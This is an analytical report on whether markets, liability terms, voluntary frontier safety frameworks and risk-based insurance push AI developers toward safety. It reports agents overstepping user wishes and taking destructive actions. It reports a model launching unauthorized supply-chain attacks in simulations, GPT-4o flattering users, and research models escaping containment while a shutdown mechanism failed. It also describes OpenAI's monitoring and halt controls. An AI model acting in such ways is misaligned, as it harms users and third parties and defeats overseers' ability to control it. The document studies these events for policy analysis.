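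A model can also improve for its buyers while getting worse for everyone else. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, may be an example. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) credits it with a significant reduction in hallucinations, or invented facts. Before the model's release, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether it would launch unauthorized attacks during a simulated hacking exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity, so the result describes what the model attempts. Ordinary customers would be using it with the filters on, and few of them would have noticed in their daily work that it was more prone to such attacks.

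Users notice damage to their own projects. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, mostly from sites that programmers use. About 43 percent of the reports describe an agent that did more than its user wanted, and 17 percent describe destructive actions. Only 15 reports, or 0.4 percent, mention a hidden backdoor. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI model sorted them into categories. Backdoors may well be rare, but users can't report the ones they never find, and other people harmed by an agent might not know that one was involved.

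### What buyers choose

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, write the value of an AI investment to a cautious buyer as

value = *E* − *λ* × *σ*

where *E* is the average return, *σ* measures how much the return varies, and *λ* is the buyer's dislike of risk. Suppose a fast, erratic system returns $1 million on average with a *σ* of $0.6 million, while a steadier one returns $0.9 million with a *σ* of $0.2 million. A buyer with a *λ* of 0.5 values them at $0.7 million and $0.8 million and picks the steady system. At a *λ* of 0.1, the values are $0.94 million and $0.88 million, and the erratic system wins.

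The formula explains why the same safety information can influence one buyer but not another. Tomei and colleagues add that *λ* is low when enthusiasm for AI is high, so demand for safety may be weakest during a boom. *E* counts only the buyer's own returns, so harm to other people is included only if it reduces those returns.

Many buyers will not look at safety figures separately. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an overall ranking, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the guessing rate a weight of 5 percent. If GPT-6.2 Astra guessed as rarely as Gemini 4 Argon, its overall score would rise by less than 3 points. Astra scored 5 points higher than its predecessor and took second place, so a buyer who read only the ranking would not have known that its guessing rate had risen from 50 to 59 percent.

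Prices show no clear premium for reliability. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar overall scores. Artificial Analysis calculated that Opus cost $10.04 per task at standard prices and Carbon cost $7.76, although Opus guessed far more often. Customers may have been paying for Opus's better coding, and Google had so far opened Carbon only to selected users. List prices also don't measure how much anyone bought.

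Blind votes are somewhat more encouraging. On the Arena website, people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon tied for first place, within the margin of error, in the week of November 9 to 15. Argon had scored 9 points below Carbon on Artificial Analysis's overall index, so ability does not explain its popularity. Voters may like a model that admits ignorance, but they may equally like its tone, and they don't pay for the answers or live with the consequences.

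Purchases would be better evidence, but those who publish purchasing figures often have a stake in the result. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical decision-makers for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Only 11 percent had changed suppliers in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. If that is typical, a developer with a poor safety record would lose customers slowly. The survey is also more than a year old, and this market changes quickly.

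Investors have punished at least one visible AI mistake. In February 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard making a false claim about a space telescope. But Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before the drop. If investors mainly feared that Google was falling behind, the loss gave Google a reason to move faster.

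Developers respond when customers complain about the product itself. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and promised to prioritize this in upcoming releases. Competition can plausibly deliver that sort of improvement, but a model that is nicer to work with may not be safer.

### When users prefer the worse behavior

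On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and praised bad ideas. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had started using ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. It believed this had weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Before the launch, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which specifically measured flattery, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it because of those users' response.

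These users could see every word the model wrote and still rated the flattering version highly, so hidden quality, the problem in Akerlof's used-car market, does not explain this episode. The harm, such as a bad decision the model had encouraged, would come later, and the user might never trace it back to the chatbot. A company that optimizes for immediate ratings will tend to produce more flattering responses.

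Public ridicule led OpenAI to withdraw the April update to GPT-4o within days, faster than any regulator would have managed. So customers can also correct a developer, at least when the fault is glaring enough for people to post screenshots of it. A milder version of the update might have survived. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. So many users protested that OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. The restored model didn't include the April update, and people missed it for various reasons, including its warmth and their own habits. But some of them were willing to pay for a model that OpenAI considered more prone to flattery than GPT-5.

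### A customer that objected to the safeguards

The US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in July 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that fire without human control. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not decide how the military operates.

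Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said allowed all lawful uses but also contained limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic went to court. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

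Anthropic's restrictions mainly protected third parties whom the government might watch or a weapon might hit by mistake. The customer gained nothing from the restrictions and saw them as a defect. When Anthropic refused to drop them, a competitor took the business, as the theory predicts for a safeguard that doesn't benefit the buyer.

Two things make the case less typical. First, an ordinary customer can only take its money elsewhere, but this one could also put a damaging label on Anthropic and order other agencies to leave, so the pressure was much stronger than market pressure alone. Second, many consumers took Anthropic's side. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US download chart, and the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on February 28 as on the day before.

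Those consumers were rewarding a restriction that mostly protected other people, which purely selfish buyers would not do. But they acted during a week of national headlines, and few safeguards get that much publicity. One day of deletions is also weak evidence about lasting market share, and some people may have been reacting more to the Trump administration than to the terms of an AI contract.

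### Who pays when the model fails

Buyers can also use contracts to demand safety. A deployer that cannot inspect a model could insist that the developer pay for the model's failures, which would give the developer a reason to prevent them. But standard terms largely shield the developer. OpenAI's agreement with business customers caps its liability at what the customer paid in the twelve months before the incident. OpenAI also promises to cover some claims by outsiders (an indemnity), but mainly those about intellectual property, such as copyright.

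Suppose a deployer pays a developer $300,000 a year, and each year there is a 2 percent chance that a fault in the model will cost the deployer $10 million. The developer could remove the fault for $50,000 per customer, which is less than the deployer's expected loss of $200,000 a year. But the developer would never owe more than $300,000, so removing the fault saves it an average of only $6,000 in payments. If a failure would also drive the customer away, and the customer's future business is worth $1 million to the developer, removing the fault saves another $20,000 on average. The total of $26,000 is still less than the $50,000 cost.

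The deployer, by contrast, bears $9.7 million of the $10 million loss, so it has a strong incentive to be careful. It can have employees check the model's answers, limit what an agent may do, or keep the model away from important decisions. This makes sense for many failures, because the deployer knows what it is using the model for. But it cannot retrain the model. In principle, it could offer the developer an extra $60,000 to remove the fault, and both would be better off. To do so, however, it would need to know that the fault existed and be able to check that the developer had fixed it.

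Third parties never agreed to the cap, so it does not limit what they can claim from OpenAI under accident law. But the agreement also requires business customers to cover claims against OpenAI arising from their own applications. If a stranger wins $2 million from OpenAI because of a deployer's chatbot, OpenAI can require the deployer to pay, and bears the loss only if the deployer cannot. A developer therefore has more reason to worry about harm to strangers when its customers are small and poor than when they are large and rich. CSIS concludes that caps on suppliers' liability shift the remaining risk to deployers, and from deployers to consumers.

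Even large deployers accept such terms, partly because only a few companies offer the most capable models. A buyer that walks away has few alternatives, and those may have similar terms. But limited choice can't be the whole explanation, because software companies in much more crowded markets impose similar terms. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes how software makers generally sell their products "as-is" and disclaim all liability in contracts that consumers have little or no power to negotiate. Makers of physical goods used similar disclaimers until American courts threw them out in the mid-twentieth century, but the practice survived in software, and AI developers inherited it.

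Buyers have sometimes obtained better terms. Tomei and colleagues note that some AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep selling to corporate customers who were worried about the risks. The copyright pledges that spread from Microsoft to its competitors in 2023 fit this pattern. Corporate lawyers understood the copyright risk, and their own companies would have been the ones sued.

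Hyperdimensional argues that competition over contract terms could go further. Cloud computing companies already indemnify customers for low-risk uses, and AI developers could offer generous terms to a florist and stricter ones to a hospital, with AI systems negotiating the details. But these contracts would protect bystanders only if they included terms for them, and neither side has much reason to ask for such terms unless the law makes one of them pay for harm to bystanders. The essay excludes catastrophes from the scheme because managers tend not to think about losses that extreme.

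## Do AI companies keep voluntary safety commitments when rivals do not?

Since 2023, most leading AI developers have published a frontier safety framework, which sets out what the company will do before its most advanced ("frontier") models can cause a catastrophe. The frameworks mostly protect third parties, and customers have little reason to pay for other people's safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have also written down what they will do if competitors are less careful.

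### What the companies promised

A typical framework is a set of if-then promises. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. It concerns "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the "High" level if, for example, it can help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI has to put adequate safeguards in place before releasing such a model. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI has to stop development until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough. A group of OpenAI's own leaders judges the safeguards, and top management can overrule the group.

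Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025 and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below the limits they had set. Four more companies signed later. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 published frameworks by March 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI released a draft on time but took six months to publish the final version, which it had promised within three.

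The companies also borrowed from each other. In footnotes to its framework, OpenAI credits Anthropic's policy for two kinds of internal report and Meta's for some of the criteria it uses to choose which risks to track. When it announced the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said that some competitors had installed filters similar to its own against bioweapon requests. This is roughly what supporters of market pressure hope for, but governments helped by organizing the Seoul summit. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to publish frameworks, so a company that publishes one today may simply be obeying the law. In 2026 OpenAI wrote a separate framework based on the Californian and European definitions.

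### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's 2025 framework says the company may lower its safeguards in a given area if another developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the competitor did and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this provision.

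How much the exception allows depends on how attackers behave. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 people who want help with a weapon, and a competitor's equally capable model stops only 40. If everyone who can get past OpenAI's safeguards can also get past the competitor's, 60 people succeed whatever OpenAI does. OpenAI could then weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 50 people and still meet every condition. But if everyone tries both models and each attempt has an independent chance of success, the same change would raise the number who succeed from 62 to 80, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that it was harmless.

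Only the more careful of two companies can use the exception, and it must stay more careful than the other, so the two cannot keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other without limit. The limit depends on the least careful competitor. If that competitor has no safeguards, the exception allows very weak ones.

Anthropic's policy used to commit it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

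In the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet.

Anthropic still makes some promises regardless of what its competitors do. It will maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological weapons, and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. About once a year, it will pay an outsider to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. But it now promises to delay a model only in certain competitive situations. The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models. A model roughly meets that definition if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff, or if AI's contribution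 to research has doubled the pace of progress.

| Competitive situation | OpenAI's promise (April 2025) | Anthropic's promise (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The company is well ahead | Full safeguards | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained |
| Competitors are close, and all are careful | Full safeguards | Match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary |
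| Competitors are close, and one is careless | May lower safeguards, but only to a level above the careless competitor's | No promise to delay |

In the racing models, companies cut the most corners when their competitors are close and careless, which is also when both companies' promises are weakest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations too, but outsiders cannot hold it to that. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model largely because other companies' models are risky too, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the decision.

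### Was competition the reason?

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting its policy: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards were too hard for one company to achieve alone. For example, the research organization RAND calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

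The problem with the tests is unrelated to competition, but the difficulty of the safeguards is at least indirectly related, because a company with no competitors could wait until it had better security. Anthropic was blunter in a statement to Business Insider, where it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

The employee who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defends the changes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The employee had pushed for them for about a year and felt that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them now consider every developer's safety promises worthless.

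Anthropic had already loosened the policy several times without blaming its competitors. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level of danger one level in advance. On May 14, 2025, it decided that its next security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, and it put that standard into effect the same month. Anthropic said that so few employees could steal a model that the change would not affect the risk much. That may be right, but the company was judging its own safeguards. Competition may have added to the pressure, but a company can also weaken a promise just because keeping it is hard.

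Anthropic does not always give way to competition. In the same week that it dropped its promise to pause, it refused to drop its contract restrictions in a dispute with the Department of Defense and lost the department's business. Losing that business cost Anthropic money, but it could still develop better models, whereas a long pause could have left it behind its rivals.

### How many promises do companies keep?

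In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government, most of them in 2023. They wrote a detailed scoring guide for each promise and looked for public evidence that the company had kept it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent.

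The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. Companies have a commercial reason to keep this promise, because anyone who steals the weights also steals the product. They also have good reasons not to publish details of their security, and a company that keeps the promise without telling anyone scores the same as one that breaks it. The scores are therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do. They also can't show whether competition caused the failures, since there is no similar group of companies without competitors to compare them with.

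### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's behavior in 2026 is some of the best evidence that competition does not always weaken safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new monitoring tools meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they have to pause the training run or test.

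On September 20, another research model escaped a restricted training environment. The mechanism for shutting it down failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1. During the pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, before continuing it.

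OpenAI published stricter containment rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18. It now trains frontier models without an internet connection. The training job stops automatically if a model reaches the internet anyway, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)).

The monitoring may reduce OpenAI's training more than the pauses did. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used in development, and that OpenAI does not plan to pass the cost directly to customers. If that figure applies to all frontier training, OpenAI gets about 17 percent less training from the same computers. The two pauses together lasted about 25 days, or 7 percent of a year, and the first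 stopped only part of the company's training.

Accidents were the most obvious cause of the pauses, because each one followed an escape. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". But OpenAI was also under pressure from its own staff, some of whom had resigned by September. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the non-profit Fathom, said that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and that it would have had more trouble with its researchers if it hadn't paused.

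Fear of government may also have been a motive. OpenAI and Anthropic both faced a voluntary federal review of their models, and lawsuits over the break-in were clearly possible. OpenAI has published nothing that shows how much each motive mattered.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level for hacking until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to eWeek, its models had reached that level. The promise may also have contributed to a pause, in which case OpenAI kept it without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

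Customers seem to have had little to do with the pause. On September 11, about seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for its Astra model had left it short of computing power. The break-in had not driven away enough customers to relieve the shortage. The shortage may also have made pausing training cheaper, since the freed computers could serve customers instead.

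The pauses did not leave OpenAI far behind its rivals, either. GPT-6.2 Astra took second place in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking in November, although OpenAI may have done much of the work on it before the pauses. A company near the front can apparently stop for two weeks without falling far behind, but that is little evidence of whether it could do the same for a year.

### Competing for staff

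Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also make companies safer, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he gives an example from recruiting. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

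Amodei, one of the strongest believers in a race to the top, takes his main example from the labor market, though he says that customers "sometimes" have a similar effect. This emphasis makes sense because researchers can judge safety work better than most buyers can and are hard to replace. If they also care about strangers, they may demand precautions that no customer would pay for. But Amodei doesn't name any practice that spread this way, and his account makes his own company look good. Staff would also lose much of this power if AI took over most of their work.

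One practice that did spread was giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised this in September 2026, and OpenAI arranged it in November. Between those dates, the White House brokered an industry agreement that recommended similar steps, so recruiting was not the only pressure on OpenAI.

### What the companies want from government

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and a day later Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

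OpenAI supported the employees' open letter as a company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the company's statement that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. Signing required little commitment, because the letter asked the government to build tools and did not ask any employer to slow down. Still, the signers had inside knowledge and thought their companies might one day need help to stop racing.

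Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI labs to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing no matter what the others do, although all of them would be better off if everyone slowed down. Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with competitors, which would be one way out of the dilemma if the labs could trust each other to keep it.

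Amodei called for a slowdown that same month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed him. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argues that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

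His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first of them on its own:

1. Developers give outside evaluators ongoing access, so that others can check whether they are keeping their promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some agreements of this kind are legally difficult and would need government support.
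3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies also had a reason to look cooperative, because the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

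In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would require developers to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself. For example, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

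### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his "AI czar", called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. In September, he had objected that AI companies could slow down without permission from Washington (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Sacks considers safety the developers' responsibility and told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

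Some people who want regulation share part of this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and that the company was preparing to go public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants rules, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them.

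A leading company might prefer a law that slows every company over slowing down alone, because the law could preserve its lead. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of its nearest competitor. If it stops for three months and the competitor doesn't, its lead shrinks to one month. If a law makes every company wait three months before using a much stronger model to build the next one, Anthropic stays four months ahead. Amodei's proposed wait looks like such a law. But if a law instead barred every company from exceeding a certain level of ability until researchers had solved some safety problem, competitors could catch up while Anthropic waited.

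This doesn't show that Amodei is insincere. A company that honestly feared a disaster would also prefer a rule that binds everyone, because if it stopped alone, it would lose its lead and might not make the world much safer. Sacks's challenge to slow down first therefore can't distinguish an honest company from a cynical one. Altman's and Musk's companies compete with Anthropic, so their support is some evidence against the idea that the plan serves only Anthropic. But established companies would also support the plan if they wanted to keep out newcomers. Spending $20 million a year on audits and evaluators would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 billion, but 20% for one that brings in $100 million. Under Anthropic's policy, rules should try to spare smaller developers, so one test of the charge of regulatory capture is whether the final legislation spares them.

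Sacks is right that companies can do more alone than they sometimes suggest, as OpenAI's pauses showed. But a longer slowdown would probably require an agreement among competitors, and US antitrust law restricts agreements to limit production. Amodei can reasonably ask the government to permit such an agreement even if his company would benefit.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval of AI models. Under that approach, victims of AI accidents would have to discipline developers by suing them. Hugging Face had a strong reason to sue and knew exactly whom to blame, but decided not to.

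## Do risk-based premiums make firms more careful?

Insurers can reward precautions without a lawsuit by charging safer firms less. Researchers have studied whether this makes gas stations, drivers, oil drillers and employers more careful. Their results vary widely, partly because insurance can also make people careless.

### How a premium can reward a precaution

An insurer estimates what a client's claims will cost in an average year and adds enough for its own expenses and profit:

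premium = expected claims / target loss ratio

An insurer's loss ratio is the share of premiums it pays out in claims. With a target of 65 percent, 35 cents of every premium dollar go to staff, brokers and profit.

Suppose a company's AI agents cause an average of $100,000 in claims a year, and a safeguard costing $40,000 a year would cut this to $50,000. The premium would fall from about $154,000 to $77,000, so the company would save about $37,000 a year after paying for the safeguard. But the insurer can only offer this discount if it can verify the safeguard. If it charges every client the same rate, the company would spend $40,000 on the safeguard without reducing its premium.

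The saving is larger than the drop in claims because the formula also shrinks the insurer's allowance for expenses and profit. Some expenses, such as drawing up the policy, are the same for safe and risky clients, so a real discount might be closer to $50,000, which would still cover the cost of the safeguard.

Whether insurance makes a company more careful also depends on what the company would have done without it. The same safeguard is worth very different amounts in four situations:

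| The company's situation | What the safeguard saves it per year | Does it spend the $40,000? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, and enough assets to pay every claim | $50,000 | Yes |
| No insurance, and assets that cover only a fifth of its claims | $10,000 | No |
| Insurance at a flat rate | Nothing | No |
| Insurance at a rate that reflects the safeguard | About $77,000 | Yes |

An uninsured company that can pay for the harm it causes already has a reason to buy safeguards. Flat-rate insurance removes that reason, a problem known as moral hazard, and risk-based premiums restore it. Insurance can therefore do the most to make a company careful when the company could not have paid its victims itself. Trout calls it a "net regulatory effect" when an insurer's efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

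An insurer that can't see a safeguard can still make the client pay part of every claim. If the company in the example had to pay 20 percent of each claim, the safeguard would save it $10,000 on claims. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the company's share reached 80 percent, and few companies would want insurance that covered so little.

No premium reflects harm that never becomes a claim, so insurance adds no reason to prevent losses that victims cannot recover.

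### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Gas stations provide the best evidence that risk-based premiums can make firms more careful. Before 1990, nearly all underground fuel tanks in the United States were bare steel, which corrodes and can let fuel leak into drinking water. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency issued rules that required tank owners to show they could pay to clean up a leak and compensate anyone it harmed. Owners needed at least $1 million of cover per accident, from either an insurer or a state fund. Many owners were small businesses, and a large cleanup could easily cost more than a station's future profits were worth.

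Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared Michigan with Illinois and Indiana. All three states set up funds to insure tank owners in 1988 or 1989. An owner typically paid $100 a year per tank, whatever the tank's age or condition, and a fuel tax covered most of the cost. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent, while Indiana's was still solvent and kept running. Illinois raised its fuel tax to keep its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

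Private insurers charged more to cover riskier tanks. In 2004, one insurer's list price for a year's cover was $185 for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A previous leak added 10 to 20 percent to the price. In 1997, three insurers charged between $825 and $1,350 to cover a station with three new fiberglass tanks. For a station with three bare steel tanks from 1975, two of them asked for $3,800 and $5,610, and the third refused to provide cover.

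These differences were large enough to change an owner's plans. A double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a single-walled one but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, discounted at 5 percent a year. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year earlier saved an owner about $3,300 in premiums and cost roughly $2,700, mostly in interest. Under a state fund, the owner would have borne that cost and saved nothing on premiums.

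Yin and colleagues used state records of about 236,000 tanks from 1990 to 2003. The records included stations that had closed, so the worst stations did not simply vanish from the data. Leaks became rarer in all three states:

| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–1994 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
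| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Some of the improvement would have happened anyway, because federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to protect old tanks against corrosion. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 facilities more than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's starting rate. Across some 26,000 facilities, that meant about 400 fewer leaks a year, or more than 3,000 over eight years. At $125,000 per cleanup, the saving was around $400 million.

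About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from facilities that stayed open throughout. After 1995, those in Michigan had 16 percent fewer tanks each, while the number hardly changed in the other two states. Their average number of tanks more than 20 years old stayed level, but it rose by 31 percent at such facilities in Illinois. The other half came from facilities that closed. Those in Michigan had been leaking more often than those in Illinois, though the share that closed was no larger.

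The estimate of 3,000 avoided leaks depends on what one assumes would have happened in Michigan without the change. The state started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If Michigan had kept its old fund and its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as the rate in Illinois, it would have reached about 3.5 per 100 facilities. Private insurance would then have prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

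Owners with private insurance also had a new reason to hide leaks, since reporting one raised their premiums. Yin and colleagues doubt that many owners hid them, because state inspectors checked 30 to 40 percent of facilities in Michigan and Illinois each year, the fine for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day, and gas station buyers normally had the soil tested first. The researchers, none of whom worked for an insurer, still wanted others to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

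Conditions were unusually good for insurers. The law required every owner to have cover, and leaks were common enough to price. Insurers also didn't have to watch anyone at work, because a tank's age and material were easy to check and predicted much of the risk. Yin and colleagues compared risk-based cover with flat-rate cover, so their result can't show that owners would have bought insurance voluntarily, or that insured owners took more care than uninsured ones would have.

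Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that compulsory insurance has advantages over both fines and safety rules. Small firms can escape fines by going bankrupt, and agencies don't have enough inspectors to enforce detailed rules at every gas station. Checking that a station is insured takes much less work. But in Michigan, state inspections and federal fines also helped reveal leaks, so the premiums worked alongside regulation.

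### Drivers who let their insurer watch

A car insurer can look up a driver's age and past accidents, but it can't normally see whether the driver is speeding. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies a large American insurer that invited new customers to plug a tracking device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, speed, hard braking and night driving, and it could beep when someone drove badly. Customers got a small discount for signing up. The insurer then used their driving scores to raise or lower their premiums, with an average discount of about 7 percent.

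The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers' claims during and after monitoring, and used unmonitored drivers to account for general trends. They estimate that a driver monitored for a full six months would cost about 30 percent less to insure than the same driver without monitoring, but the improvement did not last after monitoring ended.

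Some people probably drive better just because they know someone is watching, and the study could not separate this from the effect of the discount. Only 10 to 20 percent of new customers completed the program, and those who declined may have been less able to change how they drove. Forcing everyone to use the device might therefore improve driving by less than 30 percent.

Volunteers were also safer drivers to begin with, so the change in their behavior explains only 64 percent of the gap in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers. Identifying safer drivers lets the insurer offer them a better price, but it doesn't prevent accidents.

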